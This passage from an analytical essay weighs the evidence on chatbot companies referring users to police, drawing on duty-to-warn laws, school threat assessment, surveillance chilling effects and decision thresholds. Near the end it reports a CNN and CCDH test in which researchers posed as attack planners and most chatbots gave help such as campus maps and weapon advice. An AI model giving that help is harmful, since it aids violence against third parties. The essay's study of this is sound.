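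The difference between a duty to warn and a duty to protect also matters in practice. A therapist whose only duty is to warn may make two phone calls and feel finished, although seeing the patient again the next morning might do more to prevent a killing. According to *Back to the Past in California*, later court decisions and jury instructions narrowed California therapists' duty back to a duty to warn, until psychiatrists lobbied successfully for a new law.

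### Homicide rates after duty-to-warn laws

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether these laws saved lives. States adopted them at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere. He used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between states. If Louisiana always has more murders than Vermont, that difference doesn't affect the estimate of what the laws did.

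Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. Homicide rates are normally given per 100,000 people, so that would mean about 40 more killings a year in a state of 10 million.

His proposed explanation is that patients avoid treatment that would have kept them from violence because they know a therapist may have to report them. An earlier draft, reposted by Behar (2010) in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, also suggests that therapists have a reason to avoid the most dangerous patients. Avoiding them spares a therapist from having to decide what to do about a threat. The next section covers whether people hold back when they expect to be reported.

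Edwards writes that the result survived changes to the model and several falsification tests, but it still calls for caution because states did not adopt the laws at random. A state that was already worried about violence, or had just had a notorious killing, may have been more likely to pass one, and homicide might have risen there anyway. American homicide rates also climbed in the late 1980s and fell sharply in the 1990s, at different speeds in different places, which makes it hard to isolate the laws' effect. The estimate was about 9 per cent in the 2010 draft, according to Behar's headline, so it evidently depends on choices on which careful researchers might differ.

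The size of the effect is also surprising. A 5 per cent rise implies that therapists would otherwise have prevented about one killing in 21, by treating the killer or hearing about the plan. Most killers were presumably not about to start therapy. State homicide rates can't show whether the killers had avoided therapists, which is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

Even if Edwards is right about therapists, chatbots could be different. A person who stops confiding in a therapist loses professional treatment, but a chatbot might have comforted him or helped him choose a gun. Deterring people from telling chatbots their plans could therefore raise violence, lower it or have no effect. It would also remove the messages that the company hoped to detect.

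### Threat assessment in schools

The best evidence that responding to a report can do some good comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed guidelines for handling pupils' threats without automatic suspension. A team, usually including an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer based at the school, works through seven steps, starting with what the pupil said and meant. The team treats "I'm gonna kill you" as transient if it was a joke or a burst of temper, and often settles the matter the same day. If the threat seems serious, the team investigates further, takes precautions and tries to deal with the quarrel or trouble behind it.

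*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a randomised trial that Cornell ran with Allen and Fan. The researchers randomly chose 20 of a school district's 40 schools for training, and the other 20 waited a year for it. Over that year, the schools learned of threats by 201 pupils, split almost evenly between the two groups.

| Response to the pupil | Trained schools | Schools that waited |
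|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Because schools were chosen for the training at random, the training very probably caused these large differences. But the differences mostly reflect whether staff did what they were trained to do. The trial can't show that the counselling worked or that the other pupils were safer.

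Only seven of the 201 pupils carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare the groups on violence. If 3.5 per cent of pupils who make threats act on them, a trial would need roughly 1,300 such pupils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. That calculation treats pupils as independent, so a trial that randomised whole schools would need more. The seven cases also cover threats of any kind, which could include a promised fist fight. Shootings are so much rarer that no school district could run a trial large enough to measure an effect on them.

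Avoiding suspension may still be quite valuable. Suspended pupils tend to misbehave more afterwards and are more likely to drop out, though this must be partly because of which pupils get suspended. Adults can also watch a pupil who stays in school, though a parent whose child was the target might reasonably see his staying as a drawback.

Cornell and Lovegrove found no significant difference between Black and white pupils in how much they benefited, but the comparison included only 48 white pupils, so the trial could have detected only a large gap. In earlier field tests, pupils in special education made a disproportionate share of threats but did not receive disproportionately more suspensions. This is encouraging because those pupils would receive the most flags if a school used software alone.

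Larger comparisons are consistent with the trial's results but are weaker evidence. Across Virginia, the 971 schools that used the guidelines had 19 per cent fewer long-term suspensions and 8 per cent fewer short-term ones than the 824 that did not. The schools chose whether to use the guidelines, and a head teacher who dislikes suspending pupils is more likely to adopt a programme designed to avoid it. Cornell helped produce much of this research, and *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020), a later evaluation, discloses that he is the programme's main developer, so teams with no stake in the programme should repeat the trial.

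A chatbot company could copy the seven steps but not a school's daily contact with the pupil. It could get closest by referring teenagers to people who already know them, which is roughly what OpenAI tries to do by alerting parents. No trial has shown whether teenagers get help, are beaten or see no change after those alerts.

### Duties to report child abuse

All American states require some professionals, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected child abuse. Some states extend the duty to every adult, which lets researchers test whether a wider duty helps identify more abused children.

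*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (2017) uses records of 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. States that required everyone to report suspected abuse did not have higher rates of reports or of confirmed reports. In those states, members of the public made a larger share of the reports, and reports were less likely to be confirmed, especially when they came from people without professional training. Requiring everyone to report seems to have changed who reported without helping to identify more abuse.

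Research on neglect suggests something similar. Using 2019 data, the research organisation Child Trends found that reporting policies did not, overall, help people detect neglect more accurately.

Pennsylvania legislators widened reporting duties after a sexual abuse scandal. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) compared the five years afterwards with the five before. Officials investigated thousands more children as possible victims of sexual abuse, but they did not substantiate more cases.

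All three comparisons rely on what investigators confirmed, which can differ from what happened. An overloaded office might confirm fewer cases because each caseworker has less time. Fear of being reported might also have reduced abuse even if the number of confirmed cases stayed flat. States that adopt a universal duty to report may differ from the others in ways that a single year's data can't reveal.

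Still, the results count against assuming that more reports mean more real cases. Even under the existing laws, investigators substantiated only 17 per cent of child abuse reports nationwide in 2020, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*. The evidence is mainly about extending the duty to report from professionals to everybody else, so it doesn't show that doctors and teachers should stop reporting. A chatbot company's reviewers fall somewhere between the two groups, because they may have training but have never seen the person they are reporting.

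### Testing what a referral does

Of these responses, threat assessment by people who can talk to the person and follow up seems most likely to help, mainly because it leads to more support and less exclusion. Hospitalising people in borderline cases appears to have been harmful in Pittsburgh. Wider duties to report child abuse have led to more investigations or weaker reports without identifying more victims, and the evidence on duty-to-warn laws is worrying but fragile. No one has published a trial or natural experiment on account bans, calls to a trusted contact, or police visits prompted by a chatbot company.

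The invented company in the section on arithmetic referred 144 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. If doctors hospitalised 100 of the harmless people as borderline cases, with the same effects as in Pittsburgh, then by a rough calculation about one more of them would die by suicide or overdose within three months. Most people would accept that risk if the police also stopped dozens of murders, but not if they stopped none, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

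A trial of whether referrals prevent killings would take far too long. Suppose that referred users were as dangerous as the Australians convicted of threatening to kill, about one in 320 of whom killed someone in an average year. Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a response that halved this rate. Recruiting both groups would take more than 37 years at OpenAI's recent pace of some 200 referrals a quarter. Also, nobody would agree to ignore credible threats to create a control group.

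A smaller trial could compare two responses to borderline cases, such as sending officers alone or with a mental health worker. It could measure injuries, hospital stays, lost jobs and whether the person accepted help, which are all common enough for a smaller trial to measure. According to Stanford's *Can We Do Better Than Involuntary Hospitalization?*, the Pittsburgh team is already running a randomised trial with a related group. It offers payments to people who keep up with long-acting antipsychotic injections, in the hope of preventing the crises that lead to hospitalisation. The team expects to finish by 2029.

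Companies might also have the data for a natural experiment. If flagged conversations go to whichever reviewer is free, some users will have had a strict reviewer and others a lenient one, much like the patients in Pittsburgh. Researchers could then estimate how a referral affects borderline users without withholding one from anybody. They would need a great many cases and information about what happened to the users afterwards. Allegheny County could supply that information because it links each person's court, hospital, employment and death records, whereas a chatbot company may know only that the account became inactive.

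## Surveys and experiments on whether monitoring silences people

Griffin Edwards found that duty-to-warn laws raised homicide, and suggested this was because patients avoid therapists who may report them. Critics of chatbot referrals have a similar worry, which combines three claims that need different evidence: that people say less when they feel watched, that people in trouble stop asking for help, and that would-be attackers take their plans elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence that some people read and search less freely after news of surveillance, but hardly any evidence about attackers.

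Researchers cannot easily count what people did not say. They can ask people whether they censored themselves, but those who feel strongly about surveillance are probably the most willing to answer. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28 per cent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of government surveillance. Records of what people read and search for do not depend on who agrees to answer, though they have other problems.

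### Reading and searching after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency obtained data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The news reached millions of people within days, so researchers could compare what people did before and after it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose articles that matched a list of terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell about 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

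Comparing averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way. So Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them in June 2013. The table gives each drop as a share of May's views.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 29% | Still rising |
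| The same articles without the one on Hamas | 18% | Falling |
| The 31 most privacy-sensitive | 27% | Falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | Almost none | Rising slightly, perhaps by chance |

Few people would be afraid to look up the Department of Homeland Security, so the articles in the bottom row should not have lost readers, and they hardly did. This counts against the idea that Wikipedia was losing readers in general.

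The lasting decline is less certain than the sudden drop because it depends on leaving out a single article, the one on Hamas. That article usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. With it included, readership of the whole group fell in June 2013 and then went on growing. Penney had a good reason to remove the article, but because removing it reverses the trend, the finding needs to be repeated on other data.

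The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and part of the sudden drop in June could also be that interest fading. The articles on security agencies would not fully correct for this, since fewer people would have looked them up after a bombing.

Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. He takes this as a sign of avoidance, although it is below the midpoint. This average is compatible with the drop of about a fifth, which requires only a minority of readers to stay away.

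Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. The researchers' model is, in simplified form:

search volume = *β* × sensitivity × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + usual level for that term, country and week

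The last part removes differences such as a popular term's higher volume or a quiet holiday week. *β* then measures how much more the sensitive terms changed than the others. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Marthews and Tucker found no such fall when they treated June 2012 as the date of the leaks, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Searches that might only embarrass someone in front of a friend fell in the other countries but not clearly in the United States.

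The estimate has varied between versions of the research. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change in an earlier version as small but definite, and confined to the United States. It called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions earlier research on Google that found a 5 per cent fall, which faded within months. Google publishes an index rather than the number of searches, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many searches people gave up.

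Both studies measured a reaction to publicity about surveillance, which had gone on for years without deterring people who did not know about it. If chatbot users behave similarly, whether they hold back will depend on who they think reads their chats, and they may go quiet suddenly after a news story about an arrest. The size of the effect could be quite different, though. Someone who tells a chatbot about wanting to kill a former wife reveals far more than someone who looks up dirty bombs out of curiosity, and has more reason to be careful. But the Florida woman who said she used AI like a diary seems not to have thought about anyone reading her chats.

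### Teenagers, therapy clients and abuse survivors

People lose very little by skipping an encyclopedia article on nuclear enrichment, but staying silent does more harm when they are suicidal or frightened of someone at home.

The best experiment on whether monitoring silences people concerns doctors' promises of confidentiality. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it.

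After a promise of complete confidentiality, 72 per cent of pupils said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 62 per cent after a promise with exceptions and 53 per cent when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. Hearing either promise also raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health from 39 to 46.5 per cent.

Admitting to exceptions put some pupils off, but saying nothing seems to have put off more. The gap between 62 and 53 per cent could be due to chance. By a simple test, a gap that large would appear about one time in 13 even if the limited promise made no difference. The pupils were also judging an imaginary doctor and had no secret at stake. Ford and colleagues did not ask about violent thoughts, which a teenager might guard more closely than drug use.

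Surveys of people who have something sensitive to disclose show that many hide it. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide at some time. The share who had ever hidden this from a clinician ranged from 7.2 per cent in Taiwan to 48.2 per cent in the United States.

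Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. Because everyone in the study had hidden suicidal thoughts, it can't show how often this fear silences clients in general. In the larger study by Peterkin and colleagues, the most common type of reason was "negative internal experiences", which presumably includes shame, so a promise never to call anyone would not get everybody to talk.

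Some of the 66 clients believed that mentioning even mild suicidal thoughts would get them hospitalized, which is usually wrong. Chatbot users could make a similar mistake. A suicidal user who has read about an arrest may not know that OpenAI's criteria for police referrals exclude self-harm, so the company could silence people to whom its policy does not apply. In a dissertation on the same subject, Blanchard notes that the sample had too few men, which is a serious gap for applying the findings to violence because most attackers are men.

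*Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60 per cent of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but the figure suggests that people tell an app things they would keep from a person. Users might be less candid with a chatbot that reminds them about its human reviewers.

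The survey most relevant to referrals is about domestic violence. Most American states require health workers to report injuries from partner violence, and 18 states require every adult to report child abuse. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 2,462 adults who contacted a national hotline by online chat in 2015 about abuse by a partner and filled in a questionnaire while waiting for an advocate.

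About 35 per cent said they had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. The figure was 37 per cent for women, 22 per cent for men, and 56 per cent for transgender and gender non-conforming people, although only 32 people in the last group answered. Survivors most often avoided asking friends and relatives, many of whom would have had no legal duty to report. As with hospitalisation, some people probably stayed silent because they misunderstood the rules.

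About 15 per cent of the whole sample (some of whom may also have been in the 35 per cent) had received a warning from someone they asked for help. Of these 341 people, 61 per cent changed what they said. Among those who explained how, about a third said they left things out or misrepresented them, and 23 per cent had stopped seeking help from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5 per cent said the warning had led them to tell everything so that a report would follow.

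These answers could overstate the harm because of who took part. Only about 40 per cent of those invited did so, and someone whose problems ended after a report would have had no reason to contact the hotline in 2015. The survey was therefore more likely to reach people whom reporting had not helped. This also affects the finding that, among people who had been the subject of a report, 51 per cent said it made things much worse and only 2 per cent said much better. The survey could also understate the harm, because people who had given up on asking anyone for help would not have contacted the hotline.

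### Talking despite a warning

Therapists commonly tell clients that they may break confidentiality if somebody is in danger, and clients still talk to them. *Non-disclosing youth*, an Australian survey of 513 people aged 16 to 25 who had been in therapy and had thought about suicide, found that 39 per cent had never told their clinician about these thoughts. The other 61 per cent had, although disclosure can lead to hospital. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of children and adolescents, says that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make young patients more willing to disclose sensitive matters. Together with the results from the Californian schools, this suggests that explaining the exceptions may damage trust less than leaving people to guess.

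The answer is weaker than it looks, because many clients may not have heard the warning. The same review cites a study in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. Clients who keep talking may also withhold important information. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, one study found that 31 per cent of patients had lied to or misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once.

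A therapist can also explain what would and would not lead to a call, and the client can see how the therapist reacts. Chatbot users get a policy page that most of them have probably never opened. A company could come closer to what a therapist does by posting a short notice with examples, such as that it does not report murder scenes in novels. But a detailed list would also show a would-be attacker what to leave out.

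### Where would-be attackers go

Marthews and Tucker checked whether Google users moved to services that promised more privacy after the leaks. They found that by the end of 2013 the search engine DuckDuckGo had grown to only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, peaked at about one five-hundredth of Google's daily search volume. Most people evidently kept using Google, but would-be attackers are so rare that these figures would look the same if all of them had left.

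Known cases show that some attackers don't leave. The Las Vegas driver worried enough about being traced to ask which phones need no personal information, but he put that question to ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account with the company that had banned her. Perhaps they did not expect anyone to read their chats, or did not care. However, these cases come from company records, which don't include people who plan attacks with models running on their own computers.

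A notice about police referrals might prevent some attacks by driving attackers away from the chatbot, even if the company never refers anyone. An attacker who is afraid to ask a chatbot when a building is busiest has to find out by some slower method, and may give up. No study has compared this benefit with the loss of the messages that the company hoped to detect.

The accuracy of referrals would also depend on whom a notice silenced. If it silenced half of the 1,000 or so harmless people whom the invented company referred and none of the 144 attackers, the PPV would rise from 12.6 to 22 per cent. If it silenced half the attackers and nobody else, the PPV would fall to 6.7 per cent and the company would miss another 72 attackers. People who threaten a chatbot as a joke might be the easiest to deter, since they would give up the least by stopping, but that is a guess.

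### A trial of chatbot notices

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a notice about police referrals changes what people type to a chatbot. A company could run one fairly cheaply by assigning users at random to see different wording when they open a chat:

- the company's existing terms, with no extra notice
- a notice that staff may read flagged conversations
- the same notice, adding that staff may call the police about an imminent threat to someone else
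- the notice about staff and police, with examples of what the company does not report, including suicidal thoughts

The company would then count how many users in each group mentioned wanting to hurt someone, mentioned suicide, followed a link to a helpline or stopped using the product. If 1 per cent of users normally mention such thoughts in a month, a trial with about 150,000 users in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 0.9 per cent. A company as large as OpenAI could easily find that many users.

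The researchers should question a sample of users from each group afterwards about whether they held anything back and where else they took the problem, because counting messages would not reveal whether users who stopped mentioning suicide to a chatbot had told a friend instead, or nobody. They should also ask who the users thought could read their chats. If hardly anyone in the group without a notice knew about the reviewers, that group's openness would depend on not knowing, and its members might say less after the next widely reported arrest. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it, because software could miss some disclosures.

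This trial could show whether notices make people say less, and give a reasonable idea of whether people in trouble go without help. It could not show what attackers do, because at the invented rate of one attacker per 5 million users, a group of 150,000 would almost certainly contain none.

OpenAI could also apply Penney's method to its own records. It said in a public post on 26 August 2025 that it might refer users to the police. The company could compare how often users discussed violence with how often they discussed, say, cooking in the months before and after the post. This would be weaker evidence than a trial because changes to the model around the same time might also alter what people talk about.

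### How many false alarms people say they accept

People can approve of a reporting rule and still keep quiet because of it, so public support for monitoring is poor evidence that it doesn't silence people. Lippy and colleagues describe a study in which few abuse survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them.

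Support for monitoring can be very high. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that checks passengers for possible criminals and terrorists. Half read stories about air travel and half about sea travel. In each story, the software flagged some of 200 passengers, and officers who reviewed the flagged passengers' information found that between 1 and 30 of them were innocent. Respondents chose whether to prioritize finding criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy.

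The researchers used each person's choice to infer a range for the most false alarms that person would accept. They put the limit between 10 and 200 for someone who was shown ten false alarms and still gave priority to finding criminals, and below ten for someone who chose privacy. By fitting a statistical model to these ranges, they estimated that Finns would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9 per cent) and 22 per 200 sea passengers (11.1 per cent). Women accepted about 29 per cent more false alarms than men.

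These figures are surprisingly high, but no respondent chose the number 26. No story had more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions about higher numbers. More worryingly, the number of real criminals the software had caught varied between stories, from none to four, with no detectable effect on the answers. Respondents were therefore probably expressing a general attitude to security and privacy rather than weighing false alarms against benefits.

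Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' unusual trust in the police raised the figures, and that respondents may have thought of false alarms as happening to other people. Only 2.1 per cent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The false alarms in the stories were also mild, since an officer looked at some records and always cleared the innocent passenger.

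The percentages become implausible when applied to large populations. The researchers calculate that a rate like the one for air travel would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union. In the hypothetical chatbot's population of a billion, 12.9 per cent would be 129 million people, whereas its software wrongly flagged roughly 100,000. A survey about chatbot referrals should give respondents the number of people rather than a share of 200, and ask what they would accept if the police might come to their own home.

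## How a reporting threshold could be set

A person who would accept 99 mistaken police visits to catch one attacker has implicitly chosen a threshold of 1 per cent. Doctors make similar choices about invasive procedures. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor should do a biopsy only if the patient's risk is above 10 per cent. At that threshold, the doctor would do nine unnecessary biopsies for every cancer found, so the doctor must think missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

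### Weighing a false alarm against a prevented attack

Let *p* be the probability that a user is a real case, meaning someone who would attack if nobody intervened. Let *B* be the harm that a referral averts, on average, when the user is a real case, and let *C* be the harm it does when the user is harmless. By referring the user, a company averts *pB* of harm on average and causes (1 − *p*)*C*. It should refer when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

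refer when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent.

That figure assumes that every referral of a real attacker prevents the attack. In practice, officers may arrive too late or believe the user's excuse. If the attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm but referrals avert only a fifth of that harm, *B* falls to 19.8 times *C* and the threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent. Vickers and colleagues give a medical equivalent. If a drug prevents 10 per cent of heart attacks but gives 1 per cent of patients an equally serious side effect, doctors should prescribe it only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10 per cent. If the drug prevented 20 per cent of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

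The table applies both thresholds to the invented chatbot company with a billion users.

| Group | Share who are attackers | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users the software flagged | 0.18% | Below | Below |
| Users referred after human review | 12.6% | Above | Above |
| Users referred after review, if 5% of the harmless flagged users write just like attackers | 2.8% | Above | Below |
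| Flagged users whom the reviewers dismissed | 0.04% | Below | Below |

The company should therefore refer reviewed cases but not raw flags, even though about seven in eight of the people it refers are harmless. On average, these referrals are worthwhile unless they avert less than about 7 per cent of the harm from attacks.

A group's PPV is only an average, though, and the rule applies to each person separately. Suppose that 500 of the 1,144 people referred had named a real victim and a date, and that 140 of the 144 attackers were among those 500. Then 28 per cent of that group are attackers, compared with only 0.6 per cent of the other 644 people. Even with a threshold of 1 per cent, the company should not have referred those 644, but it could not tell this from the overall PPV of 12.6 per cent.

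The ratio of 99 is invented, like the rest of the example, and a different ratio can reverse the result. The Pittsburgh study of involuntary hospitalisation can help set a rough upper limit on the ratio. If doctors hospitalised 100 of the 1,000 harmless people referred, about one more of them would die. That is an average of a thousandth of a life lost per harmless referral, so preventing one killing could be worth at most 1,000 times as much as avoiding one harmless referral, even ignoring fear and lost wages. If referrals prevented a fifth of such killings, the threshold would be at least 0.5 per cent.

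For an attacker who would kill eight people, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.06 per cent. Reviewers can read the conversations before anyone calls the police, and only 0.04 per cent of the users they dismiss are attackers. That is below the minimum, so referring those users as well would do more harm than good, even though the figure for all flagged users, 0.18 per cent, is above it.

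This conclusion depends heavily on how many harmless people doctors hospitalise. If they hospitalised ten of the 1,000 instead of 100, the minimum would be ten times lower, and the deaths alone would no longer rule out about 99,000 extra referrals. The case against those referrals would then rest on other harms, some of which the formula leaves out.

### Harms outside the formula

Referrals can also have a chilling effect on people whom nobody referred. If each referral does an extra amount of harm *D* in this way, whether or not the referred user was dangerous, the rule becomes:

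refer when *p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*)

If referrals avert a fifth of the harm from attacks, the threshold is about 9.6 per cent instead of 4.8 when *D* equals *C*, and 14.4 per cent when *D* is twice *C*. At 14.4 per cent, the invented company's referrals no longer meet the threshold on average.

Nobody has measured *D*, and it probably isn't the same for every referral. One arrest on the national news might silence more people than 50 visits that nobody hears about. A reviewer judging a single case can't see this effect, so senior managers would have to consider it when they set the threshold for everyone. They should also consider any attackers who give up because they are afraid to ask a chatbot for help, which would make *D* smaller.

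The police also have limited time, which is why Mike German, the former FBI agent, objects to wider reporting. Suppose they can properly investigate only 500 of the invented company's referrals. If the company sends only the 500 users who named a victim and a date, officers investigate 140 attackers. If it lowers its threshold and sends all 1,144 users without ranking them by urgency, and officers pick 500 at random, they investigate about 63 attackers, less than half as many. The company could avoid much of this loss by ranking its referrals, but only if the ranking is good and the police trust it.

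People also disagree about how to compare the harms. An unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer would harm the same patient, so the doctor can ask him which worries him more. A mistaken referral harms a harmless user for the sake of protecting a stranger. Some people would say that a visit from two polite officers is a small burden to accept for a chance to save a life. Others think the state should not frighten innocent people to protect others unless it has strong evidence against them, and they will find a threshold of 1 per cent far too low.

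The harm of a false alarm varies between people too. A deaf or autistic user may be in more danger from a police visit than another user who typed the same words. If the harm is twice as great for that user, the formula gives a threshold nearly twice as high. Many people would think it unfair to judge identical threats by different standards. A company could reduce the problem by asking the police to send someone suited to that user's needs.

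### Turning a probability into written criteria

Reviewers can't calculate the probability that a user is a threat from a transcript, so they need a list of facts to look for. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) derives one from existing law and professional rules instead of from arithmetic. It proposes eight conditions, covering when a company may refer a user, how it should do so, and what may happen to the messages afterwards.

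Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm and a judgement based on facts or made in good faith, so Cheon and colleagues treat these conditions as essential. Only the California rules require an identifiable target. A company could therefore refer a user who has not named a target, but only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance.

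OpenAI has announced that it may refer users who have not discussed a target, but it has not said which other facts would justify a referral in that case. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six major American AI companies, and none disclosed the specific facts and exceptions that determine whether a user is referred.

A company could combine their approach with the formula. It would write its criteria as facts, such as a named victim, a date or access to a gun, and track what the police found out about the users who met each one. If officers almost never found anything outside the chat to support referrals based on admiration for a past killer, for example, the company would stop referring users for that alone. Attacks are too rare to test the criteria this way, so the company would have to rely on more common findings, such as an illegal gun or a victim who had already received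 threats.

Cheon and colleagues also argue that even when a referral is justified, using the messages to punish the user needs a separate justification. If officers can use the messages only to prevent violence, a mistaken referral may take up a harmless user's afternoon. If prosecutors can charge the user for the words themselves, as they did with the Florida woman who said she used AI like a diary, the same mistake can lead to a felony case. *C* is then much larger, so the company should require stronger evidence before making a referral.

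### A separate threshold for each response

Vickers and colleagues note that a low threshold is more plausible for a skin biopsy than for a prostate biopsy, which is invasive and can cause sepsis. The ways a chatbot company can respond to a flagged user differ even more, both in how much they hurt a harmless user and in how easily an attacker can get around them.

| Response | What a harmless user may lose | How it can fail with an attacker |
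|---|---|---|
| Support message with a helpline number | A few seconds | He ignores it |
| Ended chat | A conversation that was helping | He starts another |
| Ban | The account and saved work | He opens a second account or uses another chatbot |
| Contact with a trusted person | Privacy from family or friends | The contact does nothing, or is the intended victim |
| Crisis service | Little, if it is voluntary | He refuses it |
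| Police | Safety, a job or liberty, in the worst cases | Officers arrive late or find no grounds to act |

Some precautions don't require flagging users. Under changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. Constantin reports that the limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. Historians will therefore get worse answers, but nobody will have to judge whether they are dangerous.

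A chatbot can also refuse to help with an apparent attack without anyone reporting the user. A March 2026 test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that companies had neglected this option. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, researchers posed as people planning attacks, and ten chatbots helped them about 80 per cent of the time on average, for example with campus maps or advice on choosing weapons. Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. A mistaken refusal only inconveniences a user such as a novelist, so the threshold for refusing can be far lower than the threshold for a police visit.

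Support messages can also have a low threshold. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require companion chatbots to show one after any statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would encourage the user to seek human support and give the 988 crisis line number. The bill also specifies what must happen after a second such statement.

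Crisis-line messages may lose their effect if they are shown too often. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies that fear lawsuits will show the crisis line to people who never mentioned suicide, or end conversations. A company protecting itself from a lawsuit has little reason to consider how this affects a user who only wanted to talk.

Ending a chat can do real harm when the user has nobody else to talk to. Nearly a dozen American states have passed laws requiring companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis resources, but none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of its plan to end chats about violence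 doesn't define the warning signs the company looks for or give the number of chats it has ended.

Contacting a trusted person can work well when that person has some control over the danger, such as a father who can lock up his guns. It works badly if a man has chosen his wife as his contact and is threatening her. The alert also has to arrive, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this protection had failed. Those alerts concern suicide, so they don't show how often alerts about violence fail. A company that relied on alerts instead of the police would need to know that rate.

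Having a milder response available also raises the threshold for calling the police, because the company then has to compare the police with that response rather than with doing nothing. Suppose, with invented figures again, that calling a trusted person averts 10 per cent of the harm from an attack and a police visit averts 20 per cent, but the call does only a tenth as much harm to a harmless user. If the attack is 99 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, the company should call the trusted person when *p* is above 1 per cent, and the police only when *p* is above about 8.3 per cent. Without a trusted person to call, the threshold for the police would be 4.8 per cent.

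### A crisis service for users drawn to extremism

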